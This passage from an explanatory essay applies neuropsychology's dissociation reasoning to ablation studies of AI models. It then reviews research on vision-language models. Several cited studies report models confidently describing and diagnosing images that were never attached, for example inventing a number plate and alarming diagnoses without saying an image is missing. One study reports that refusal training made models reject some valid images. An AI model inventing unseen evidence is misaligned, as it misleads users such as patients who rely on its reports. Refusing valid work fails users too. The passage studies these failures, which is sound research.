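If *e* is 0.8 and *n* is 0.5, the person perceives 80% of the lights and reports 40%. Perception looks spared and report looks impaired, even though report depends completely on perception. H.M. showed the same pattern, which a single-route model predicts.

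The counterpart of K.F. would be a system that has lost perception but still gives accurate reports. If its reports depend on perception, it could be accurate only by guessing. This possibility matters a great deal with AI models, because a model that names the right finding for a blank scan may have guessed it from the wording of the question.

Psychologists who study unconscious perception have dealt with this problem for decades. They compare a direct measure, in which people say what they saw, with an indirect measure, such as the effect of a hidden stimulus on how quickly people respond to the next one. The traditional evidence for unconscious perception is a direct measure at chance and an indirect measure above it. Drawing on a framework he published with Dirk Vorberg in 2006, Schmidt (2008) explains in *Measuring unconscious cognition* that this evidence works only if the direct measure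 would detect even the slightest awareness. He compares an ordinary measure to an old barometer whose needle sticks until someone taps the case, so the pressure can change without the needle moving.

G.Y.'s button presses illustrate the point, since asking him about seeing missed something that asking about awareness picked up.

Schmidt also insists that the two measures concern the same feature of the stimulus and use the same stimuli and responses. Dehaene and colleagues, for example, showed people a digit too briefly to notice, followed by a second digit that they had to classify as above or below five. People were quicker when both digits fell on the same side of five. But when the researchers tested awareness of the first digit, they asked people to detect it or to tell it from random letters, not to judge whether it was above or below five, which was the information that had affected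 their speed.

Researchers testing AI models can easily make the same mistake of comparing tasks that differ in difficulty. A probe trained to detect a nodule has an easier task than a model asked to describe the whole scan. If the probe detects the nodule but the description omits it, the model may have encoded the nodule without being able to report it, or it may have written about something else. Asking the model directly whether there is a nodule makes the comparison fairer.

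Schmidt prefers evidence from a manipulation that moves the two measures in opposite directions. Vorberg, Schmidt and colleagues briefly showed people an arrow, covered it with a larger one, and had them press a key for the direction of the second. People responded faster when the hidden arrow pointed the same way. In one version of the experiment, both arrows lasted 42 milliseconds. As the delay between them grew, people at first became markedly worse at identifying the hidden arrow, yet its effect on their speed kept increasing. A single source of information cannot raise one measure and lower the other if more information never lowers either. This argument holds even if the direct measure misses some awareness and people are partly aware of the stimulus throughout.

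This is the same argument that ruled out a single resource in two patients, and it has the same limit. Suppose that perception improves from 0.6 to 0.8 while the later reporting steps deteriorate from 0.9 to 0.5. An indirect measure that tracks perception rises, while accurate report, the product of the two, falls from 0.54 to 0.40. The second quantity here is the difficulty of reporting, and it doesn't have to be a second, unconscious kind of vision or, in an AI model, a separate source of reasoning.

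### Proof or the best explanation

Critics have often treated double dissociation as a failed proof. In *What do double dissociations prove?*, Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone (2001) made the deeper objection that the search for dissociations assumes separate modules from the start.

Van Orden and colleagues' main example was reading. People with surface dyslexia can read regular words and made-up ones but mispronounce irregular ones, so that "pint" rhymes with "mint". People with phonological dyslexia can read real words but struggle with made-up ones such as "slint". The usual explanation is that one route looks up whole words and another converts letters into sounds. Van Orden and colleagues objected that theorists never settle which patients count as pure cases of either disorder. Theorists with different ideas about the modules exclude different patients, then look for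 purer cases and add more exclusions, a process that has no natural end and keeps generating new modules.

Davies argues that a dissociation justifies inferring separate processes if they explain the result best. Critics object that a dissociation does not prove the processes are separate. Davies replies that neuropsychologists never relied on a special rule of deduction, and that no science has a rule that leads with certainty from data to an explanation.

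Henson explains in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that Saul Sternberg worked out which patterns of data follow if a task involves separate modules, whereas experimenters usually want to infer the modules from the data. For that inference, one of Sternberg's patterns, in which two factors have additive effects on a combined measure, provides no evidence about whether there is more than one module.

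The explanatory reading can be put in terms of probability. Let DD be the discovery of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives:

New odds of two routes = old odds × Pr(DD | two routes) / Pr(DD | one route)

Davies considers a simplified brain with only two locations. If there is one route, the probability of finding a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two routes, each in its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place. If there are two routes and both spread over the whole brain, it is 0.001 wherever the injuries are. Treating these four two-route cases as equally likely gives an average of 0.0255, so a double dissociation multiplies the odds of two routes over one by 25.5. If researchers also know that the injuries are in different places, the factor rises to 50.5.

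Such a shift may still not be enough to justify inferring two routes. If other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 against two routes, a factor of 25.5 in their favor would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1 against.

The extra support from location also depends on both brains having the same layout. If there were an even chance that the two routes were swapped between the two patients, knowing where the injuries were would add nothing, and the factor would stay at 25.5. Two copies of an AI model have the same layout by construction, so an experimenter can rely on this assumption more safely than a neurologist can.

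Davies' account answers the complaint about proof more fully than the one about pure cases. If theorists can dismiss any patient who doesn't fit their theory as impure, it is hard to say what a two-route theory predicts, and the probabilities in the formula mean little. But theories without separate modules for each task have a similar problem. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of word meanings but can still read irregularly spelled words like "pint" aloud. According to one network theory, these patients relied unusually little on meaning when they read before their illness. Coltheart calls this explanation circular, since there is often no independent record of how a patient read before the illness.

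An experimenter can test an AI model before damaging it and decide in advance what will count as a spared ability. That leaves much less room to change the definition after seeing the results, though the experimenter still has to choose the tasks.

### One patient and a few controls

All of these arguments assume that the differences between scores are real. Neuropsychologists usually compare one patient with a small group of healthy people, and they often call a score impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the group's average. By that rule, a patient who scores 2.1 standard deviations below average on one task and 1.9 below on another has one impaired ability and one normal one, even though the two scores barely differ.

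John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and Colin Gray (2003) therefore proposed that the difference between the patient's two scores should itself be statistically significant. How surprising a difference is depends on how closely the two scores go together in healthy people. If *ρ* is the correlation between them, and each score is in standard deviations from the average, then:

Standard deviation of the difference = √(2 − 2*ρ*)

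Suppose a patient scores 2.5 standard deviations below average on one task and 1.0 below on the other, a gap of 1.5. If the correlation between the tasks is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 1, and about 13% of healthy people would show a gap at least that large in either direction. If the correlation is 0.8, only about 2% would, so the same scores are much better evidence of a dissociation. These percentages assume bell-shaped scores and a large control group. With only a handful of controls, the average, the spread and the correlation are all uncertain, which the later test that Crawford and Garthwaite published in 2005 allows for.

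Guarding against false positives can make researchers miss real effects. McIntosh notes in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology* that this second error has received far less attention in work on these tests. It is a particular problem for dissociations because they require showing that one ability is intact. A score that does not differ significantly from the controls' may mean only that there were too few controls to detect a deficit.

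*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* suggests dropping the requirement for a clear deficit and keeping only the significant difference between tasks. In simulations, this made real dissociations easier to detect. But it does not rule out resource artefacts. Two patients could meet the simpler standard in opposite directions even if both tasks rely on a single resource that is more damaged in one patient than in the other, like the mildly and severely injured patients in the earlier table. So researchers still have to compare the patients with each other on each task.

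The way cases are selected for publication adds to the uncertainty. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* criticizes cognitive scientists for seeking strong dissociations and often ignoring how rare they are. Some may be statistical flukes, while the much more common weak dissociations suggest that functions change gradually across the cortex. Suppose clinics test 400 patients whose two abilities are equally impaired, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. About 20 patients will appear to show a dissociation, roughly ten in each direction. A report on the most striking patient from each group would then appear to show a double dissociation.

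Experimenters who ablate an AI model can make far more comparisons than a clinic can. If they remove 1,000 parts one at a time and none has a selective effect, the same test will still produce about 25 apparent dissociations in each direction. They can check such results by choosing the most promising parts with one set of questions and then repeating the ablations on a fresh set. This is often difficult with patients, because they tire and remember the first test.

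## Lesion experiments on systems whose design is known

Repeating an ablation on new questions can show that a dissociation is real, but not that researchers have explained it correctly. To check an explanation, they need a system whose design they already know, so they can damage it, draw the conclusion a neuropsychologist would draw, and compare it with the design. Researchers have tried this on small neural networks, an electrical circuit and a computer chip.

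### One reading network, two opposite deficits

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, cite a patient, P.W., who read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. The only exception they knew of was C.A.V., who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones, failing on "milk" and "tree" but reading "applause" and "evidence". If the two patients' word lists were comparable, P.W. was better at concrete words and C.A.V. at abstract ones, so a difference in severity cannot explain the scores.

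David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) used a network that Plaut and Shallice had described earlier to challenge the conclusion that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

The network turned spelling into meaning and meaning into pronunciation. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning (such as "living") and 61 for speech sounds, with ten intermediate units at each step. Another ten units, called clean-up units, formed a loop with the meaning units. If the letters produced a slightly wrong meaning, this loop pulled it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned.

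Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". The 20 concrete words averaged 18.2 features each, and the 20 abstract words averaged 4.7. This difference reflected earlier evidence that people find it easier to make statements about concrete things. After training, the network pronounced every word correctly.

They then removed random connections from one part of the network at a time, repeating each lesion 50 times. Across all lesions, the network read 55% of concrete words and 49% of abstract ones. Nearly all of this difference came from damage to the direct route from letters to meaning. But when they removed 50% or 70% of the connections to or from the clean-up units, the network read abstract words better than concrete ones.

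The number of features explains both results. A concrete word activates many meaning units, so the clean-up loop can often restore its meaning after damage to the direct route. An abstract word activates few, so the loop can do little to restore its meaning, and reading it depends more on the direct route. Severe damage to the loop therefore impairs reading of concrete words more, while the direct route can still handle many abstract words by itself.

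Both kinds of word used both parts of the network, in different proportions, as in the invented example of two tasks that share two processes. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that, by standard neuropsychological reasoning, the lesion results would be evidence of separate modules for the two kinds of word. The lesions did correctly show that the two parts do different work, but it would be a mistake to label one part "concrete" and the other "abstract".

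### Opposite deficits from damage in the same place

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that in Plaut's 1995 study, damage to the direct route mostly impaired performance on abstract words and damage to the clean-up loop mostly impaired performance on concrete ones, but random damage in either place could produce either deficit. If so, even finding two patients with opposite deficits from injuries in the same place would not show that it contains two systems.

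Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network, which connected letters directly to meanings and the meaning units to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage between letters and meanings usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more, so the network reproduced only the first half of Plaut's finding.

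Their measure may have contributed to the second result. They scored each word by the distance between the network's output and the correct meaning, and concrete words have more features to lose. If damage turned off every meaning unit, the network would lose every word's meaning completely, but its output would be at a distance of about 4.2 from the target for a word with 18 features and only 2.2 for a word with five.

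A scatter of opposite deficits is not necessarily surprising either. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes another network with a single route and argues that its apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve. Picking the most extreme of 100 damaged copies carries the same risk as publishing only the most striking patient cases.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, raises a different concern, that small networks can produce dissociations that would disappear in larger ones. If an output unit needs a positive total to give the right answer, and it receives +6 from one unit and −4 from another, removing the first changes the total from +2 to −4, so that single unit behaves like a module. If the same total comes from 100 units contributing 0.02 each, removing any one hardly matters. Bullinaria found many such oversized contributions in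 a network with 30 hidden units (units between input and output), but very few in one with 100 hidden units doing the same task. In larger networks, apparent double dissociations became single ones, with irregular items failing before regular ones. Avoiding the problem could take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly required.

Plaut's network had only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up group. Bullinaria still accepts its main result, because the two damaged locations clearly contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a module.

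### Recognising a face without being able to name it

Some people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise familiar faces after a brain injury, still react to those faces in other ways. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images of famous faces* describes how their skin conductance may differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces, and how they learn a face's true name faster than a false one. Farah and colleagues set out to challenge one interpretation of these findings, that the visual system for recognising faces is intact but disconnected from other systems that conscious recognition requires.

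*Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property of a lesioned neural network* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) describes a simple model of face recognition that was damaged in the parts corresponding to visual processing. The damaged model still showed covert recognition in three different kinds of task. The usual inference from such a result, that the damage lies outside visual processing, would have been wrong here. The model also had no separate system for covert recognition.

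A made-up example shows how a single damaged system can behave this way. Suppose the network produces a name only if the unit for that name receives an input of at least 0.6. Before the damage, a familiar face sends 1.0 to the unit for its true name and nothing to the others. Damage cuts this to 0.4, so the network can no longer name the face. Teaching it the true name again requires strengthening the input by only 0.2, while teaching it a false name requires the full 0.6. The network will therefore relearn true names faster than it learns false ones, even though it gets none of the true names right at first. Bullinaria notes that several kinds of network relearn quickly after damage because of the information that remains.

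But covert recognition isn't enough to locate the damage. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues used a different model and reproduced the results of a patient, P.H., by altering just one set of connections. P.H. could not recognise people from their faces but showed normal effects on indirect tests. Both models account for covert recognition, so the behaviour alone is not enough to choose between them.

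The same caution applies to an X-ray model that encodes a nodule but omits it from its description. A probe may detect a trace of the nodule that is too weak to affect the text. Perception and description could then be parts of one pathway, with description requiring a stronger signal.

### Do lesions reveal what each unit does?

In 1994 Martha Farah coined the term "locality assumption" for an idea behind many interpretations of brain damage. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, describe it as the assumption that the mind consists of separable subsystems with limited interaction, so that damage to one does not affect how the others work. Farah used several models to show that double dissociations can also occur in systems whose parts interact fully. Plaut disagreed about which idea such models call into question, in the 1994 article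 *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*.

Medler and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a lesion shows what the damaged part specialised in, since parts may interact a great deal and still specialise. They trained small networks, removed one hidden unit at a time by fixing its activity at zero, and counted the errors. They also recorded what each unit responded to before the damage, which gave them an independent measure of specialisation to compare with the lesion results.

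In the first task, networks with 16 hidden units had to copy a string of eight zeros and ones, flipping the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks and lesioned each hidden unit separately. On average, 4.75 of the 16 lesions in a network impaired performance more on strings that required the flip, 3.9 impaired ordinary copying more, and the rest affected both about equally or neither. In the one network they report in detail, the units whose loss mainly impaired performance on the flipped strings were those that had detected such strings, and most of those whose loss mainly impaired copying had encoded single digits. Three units had no recognisable role, and losing them did little or no harm.

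The second task was to classify simple logical arguments. Medler and colleagues give results for two networks, which differed in how a unit converts its input into activity. Four lesions are particularly informative:

| Unit removed | Errors on "or" | Errors on "if … then" | Errors on "not both" | What the unit responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, unit 5 | 0 | 192 | 0 | "If … then" and "not both" |
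| Network 1, unit 6 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "Not both" |
| Network 2, unit 2 | 167 | 150 | 0 | "Or" and "if … then" |
| Network 2, unit 8 | 0 | 163 | 144 | "If … then" and "not both" |

Units 5 and 6 of the first network form a perfect double dissociation. A neuropsychologist would infer that unit 5 handles "if … then" and unit 6 handles "not both". The inference about unit 6 is right, but the one about unit 5 misses half of what it responded to, the "not both" arguments, presumably because unit 6 could handle those without it. In the second network, the errors matched what the two units responded to.

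Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation within a network, but that the deficits need not correspond neatly to that specialisation. Unit 5 is a warning for ablation studies of AI models, because a model that can still do a task after losing a part may have used that part for the task when it was intact.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely, down to its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

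All three games failed after 1,560 of the lesions, two failed after 200, and only one failed after 186. The other 1,565 lesions had no effect. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, lesioning each in turn produces a double dissociation between the two games.

Yet no transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors form circuits that any program can use for simple operations, such as adding two digits. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong subtracts numbers before its first frame. A transistor needed for subtraction would then look like a part for Donkey Kong, but a fourth game that subtracts early on would need it just as much. The double dissociation would correctly show that the two games rely on partly different operations, but not what those operations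 are. Calling the transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" would lead to the false prediction that the fourth game can run without it.

The test was also quite crude. A transistor that a game needs only after the first frame would have counted as unnecessary. Jonas and Kording also forced transistors to stay on instead of removing them. A transistor stuck on can send wrong signals to circuits that might have worked without it, so some of the failures may reflect interference rather than the loss of a necessary part.

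Recording from the chip could also mislead. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they knew that none of the five examples they showed was directly involved in setting that brightness.

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic lesions to a simple electrical system. It argues that double dissociations in an arbitrary modular system will typically fail to show what its modules are.

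### A network that separated faces from objects

Lesions gave a more accurate picture in an experiment by Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, reported in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022). They wanted to know why the human brain has areas that respond mainly to faces. According to *A tale of two lexica*, they first trained two networks with the same architecture, one to recognise faces and one to recognise objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it, which suggests that the two tasks benefit from different visual features.

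Dobs and colleagues then trained a single network on both tasks and lesioned the units that mattered most for each. Losing the face units mainly impaired face recognition, and losing the object units mainly impaired object recognition, although the network's design did not require it to separate the tasks. They also found separation for other visual categories, but to varying degrees.

Inferring partly separate processes from a double dissociation seems right here. But the answer was less certain in advance than for the chip, because nobody had designed the separation. The main independent support is that networks trained on one task did poorly on the other. The lesions also targeted units by their importance for each task, which a stroke could not do. If the face units were scattered among the object units, random damage might have affected both tasks equally and hidden the separation.

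The later paper *A tale of two lexica* finds that networks trained on different uses of words also develop different features, and it cites similar results by Yang and colleagues for recurrent networks trained on 20 cognitive tasks. Both findings support the general idea that training tasks shape a network's features, but they are weaker support for the lesion result because neither directly repeats the face and object lesions.

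### Which conditions large models meet

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation. Experimenters have more control over the input to a large model than they had over the games, since they can change one word of a question or one patch of an image. However, even a short description of an X-ray draws on vision, medical knowledge and grammar. An ablation that ruins the description might have damaged any of these, just as a lesion that stopped Donkey Kong might have damaged any operation the game needed. The face and object tasks were closer to a single operation, because both required the network to label a picture.

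Training can also make one task more robust to damage than another. In Bullinaria's simulations, networks learned regular items sooner than irregular ones and lost them later under damage when both were equally common in training. The order reversed when irregular items were 20 times as common. Bullinaria reports that such differences can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, even when the damage is spread throughout a network with no separate modules. Similarly, stock phrases from radiology reports may be much more common in a medical model's training data than any particular finding in a scan. If an ablation spares the phrases but not the finding, the result might therefore reflect only how often each appeared in training.

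Size helps in that a single unit is less likely to determine an answer in a large model, with thousands of units in each layer, than it was in a network with ten. But Bullinaria's condition was spare capacity relative to the task, not size alone, and nobody knows how large a network must be to do everything a large language model does. Spare capacity also makes it easier for one part to compensate for another, as unit 6 seems to have done for unit 5. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that experiments with single lesions, including double dissociations, can mislead researchers about causes. Removing parts in combination as well as one at a time would expose some of this overlap.

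Large models are also far from satisfying the locality assumption, because ablating one layer of a transformer changes the input to every later layer. In a model, though not in a patient, an experimenter can restore a later layer's original input and check whether its output recovers, to test whether the layer failed only because its input changed.

The type of damage also affects the results. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, list several methods that researchers have often assumed to be equivalent, including removing units, removing connections, weakening them and adding noise. Bullinaria found that most methods gave broadly similar results, but the choice of method changed how quickly one kind of item failed relative to another. A dissociation in an AI model is therefore more convincing if it appears under more than one kind of ablation.

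## Tests that remove or swap the image while the explanation continues

Experimenters can also leave the model intact, remove or replace the image, and check whether the model's stated reasoning changes. If it stays the same, the model did not need the image to produce it. But as Medler and colleagues' lesion experiments suggest, a model that does not need an image may still use one when it has it.

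### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. Nothing in the prompts indicated that an image was missing. For example, one asked, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" If a question also made sense without an image, the researchers added "Answer based on the image."

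GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as "mirages", and every model produced them more than 60% of the time on average. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. When the researchers asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

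The judge checked whether the model admitted that the image was missing, not whether it described one, so a confident answer that described nothing would also have counted. The examples clearly show that the models invent images, but the exact rates are less certain.

Invented diagnoses tended to be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of image. No image was attached, but this time the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. Heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common diagnoses.

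Like patients with Anton's syndrome, these models fluently describe things they cannot see. This does not rule out any of the three causal arrangements when a model does have an image, because the model may then describe and use what the image shows.

### How much of a test score depends on the image

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated:

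Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was generally highest on medical ones.

This ratio includes correct answers that come from random guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA, a microscopy test, and 43.8% without the images, for a mirage score of 71%. If every question has five options, random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores would lower the ratio to 57%, meaning the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing without the images.

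The most extreme result came from a small language model that could not process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the large models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also produced explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Neither its score nor its explanations would have revealed that it had not used the images. The comparison does not show that the small model had more radiology knowledge, because it was trained on the collection's own patterns.

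Some benchmarks don't reveal their answers this way. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a college-level benchmark, without the images. But a text-only model trained on MMMU's questions learned little from them, which suggests that GPT-4o relied on knowledge from its original training. Memory of the benchmarks themselves may also help, since without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark.

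Newer models lose much more when the questions are harder to guess. On *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 54.3% without the images. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images, and it passed four of the 522 tasks on all three blind attempts. Open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). Losses this large rule out idle input as a general account of these models' answers, but they don't rule out the chain or the side product.

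Models kept explaining their answers when the image was removed, even when their accuracy fell. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* asked whether a musician could reach out and touch the director without standing up. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly that he could not, and explained that the director was too far away. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), the average accuracy of 28 models fell from 35.5% to 21.0% when evidence was missing, but they mentioned the missing evidence in only 9.2% of their answers.

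Removing the image therefore impairs accuracy and largely spares fluency. This dissociation could easily be a resource artefact, because producing an answer that matches the image is harder than producing an explanation that only has to sound plausible.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that need the image. They run every model without images, discard each question that at least one model gets right, and then test all the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

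| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 before | GPT-5.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% | 67.1% |

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which matters to anyone choosing a model for its vision.

However, the method also discards many questions that do need the image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the text contains no clue. Real models probably make similar guesses, which would lower this figure, but the share of questions that B-Clean removes still overstates the share that can be answered from the text alone. The lower scores after cleaning also partly reflect the loss of lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned benchmarks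 only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

### Does guessing use a different process?

Asadi and colleagues next told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to "take your best guess" and give a reason. Its accuracy on all three benchmarks was lower than when it answered the same questions under a prompt that did not mention the missing image. They suggest that the model has a cautious mode for open guessing and another in which it behaves as if it had an image and draws on hidden patterns in the questions.

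The drop shows that wording alone affects how well the model answers, since the image was missing both times. But it is weak evidence for two processes, because a single process could use less of the model's knowledge when the prompt asks for a guess, much as G.Y.'s reports depended on the wording of the question. The request for a reason may also have contributed to the drop.

A general drop in performance would be a less likely explanation if open guessing worked better for some kinds of question. On MMMU-Pro, open guessing did better in five of 30 subjects and worse in 23. But there were fewer than 60 questions per subject on average, so those five results could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covered only one model. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside a model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked there for signals that accompany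 invented images.

### Why models do not mention the missing image

Guessable questions can explain why models score high without images, but not why they invent details. A model could give the most likely answer and say that it has no image.

One possible reason that models rarely point out a missing image is that the prompt implies there is one. Consistent with this, Asadi and colleagues found that an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models. Models pointed out missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that advantage.

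In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three open models questions that the image could not answer, and changed only the instructions. Telling a model to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, or just to refuse if it should not answer, raised refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points. An instruction to refuse harmful requests had much less effect, so the models were not just reacting to any mention of refusal. But a refusal does not prove that a model recognised what was missing.

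Models also misjudge missing inputs when nothing in the prompt suggests that those inputs are present. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model named a film's genres from either its poster or its plot summary and predicted what it would answer with both. The typical model changed its answer for 70.1% of films after receiving the other input, but the typical rate of predicted changes was below 10% on every task.

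These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Adding one genre to a list counted as a changed answer, and the prompt said that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without that reminder, two models predicted changes for 32.0% of films instead of 10.3%. Actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in most retests with different wording.

The results also depend on what is wrong with the evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) found that models rarely declined to answer under standard prompts, but tended to decline when the image or text evidence was absent. When the evidence was degraded or contradictory, the models tried to make sense of it.

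Training offers a deeper explanation. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that ignoring an image may cost a model little during training. If *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, and *H* measures average uncertainty, then for the best possible predictors:

Extra training loss from ignoring the image = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

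When the image always settles the answer, a model that ignores it loses a full bit of information per question if yes and no are equally common, but only 0.29 bits if 95% of the answers are yes. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so it doesn't train the model to decline to answer.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to answer questions paired with the right image and to decline when the image was blank or one of two kinds of wrong image. The rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and the models stopped inventing content for blank images. However, the training also made them sometimes refuse valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

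This fits the idea that models invent images because they have never learned to decline. A low penalty for ignoring the image seems less important, because training that only rewarded a model for assigning its answer a higher probability with the right image than with a wrong one left the mirage rate almost unchanged. Correcting a behaviour with new training does not prove that the old training caused it, but general refusal training did not produce the same improvement.

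### Changing the image after the reasoning has begun

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether a model goes back to an image it already has, which removing the image cannot show. They changed the image halfway through the model's explanation, using 800 pairs they had built of similar images that gave different answers to the same question. In one pair, an angle of 60 degrees became 50.

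After a model had reasoned about one image in a pair, the researchers replaced it with the other, added "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the model's own text, and let the model continue. The model processed the new image and all the text from scratch, so only its written reasoning carried anything over from the old image. Five volunteers found the relevant difference between the images in every pair they checked.

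They tested 15 open models, including "instruct" versions, trained to follow instructions, and "thinking" versions, trained to write a long chain of thought. The table compares accuracy on the new image alone with accuracy when the same image arrived midway.

| Model | New image alone | New image midway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 81.8% | 36.6% |
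| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL Instruct | 57.0% | 29.0% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL Thinking | 76.0% | 19.6% |

(Shi and colleagues' own figures for the losses differ by a few points because they subtract from accuracy on the original images.)

In some families, but not all, the thinking versions lost about twice as much or more. The thinking model OpenVLThinker-7B lost 18.9 points, slightly less than the 20.1 lost by Qwen2.5-VL-7B Instruct. The length of the reasoning may partly explain the larger gaps. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking was less accurate after the swap when it kept more of its earlier reasoning.

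These results rule out two of the causal arrangements in their pure form. The new image and the question are the same in both columns, so the inherited reasoning must have caused the losses and cannot be only a side product. The image cannot be idle input either, because the stronger models usually answered correctly for both images when given each one separately, even though the question was the same and the correct answers differed.

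A chain, possibly mixed with a direct effect of the image, fits better. The instruct versions of Qwen still got about 60% right after the swap, so their answers often followed the new image despite the old text. The new image could have affected the answers directly or through the reasoning the model wrote after the swap.

The statement about checking the figure had little effect, even though the reasoning before it strongly affected the answer. Shi and colleagues also swapped images at points where the models had written such statements themselves, and accuracy was about the same or lower. When the new image was completely unrelated to the original, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking detected the change only 35.6% of the time.

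Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking could use the new image when someone else asked it to look. It scored 85.4%, about as well as on the new image alone, when a new user message said "Check the image again and re-examine". In a smaller thinking model, doubling the attention to the image raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8% without a user request. The models were therefore failing, at least partly, because they didn't use visual information that was available to them.

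This limits the argument in *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, a position paper claiming that a model reasoning in words is working in text, without access to visual detail. The claim might still hold for details that are hard to put into words, unlike an angle or the colour of a cube.

### Correct answers from misread pictures

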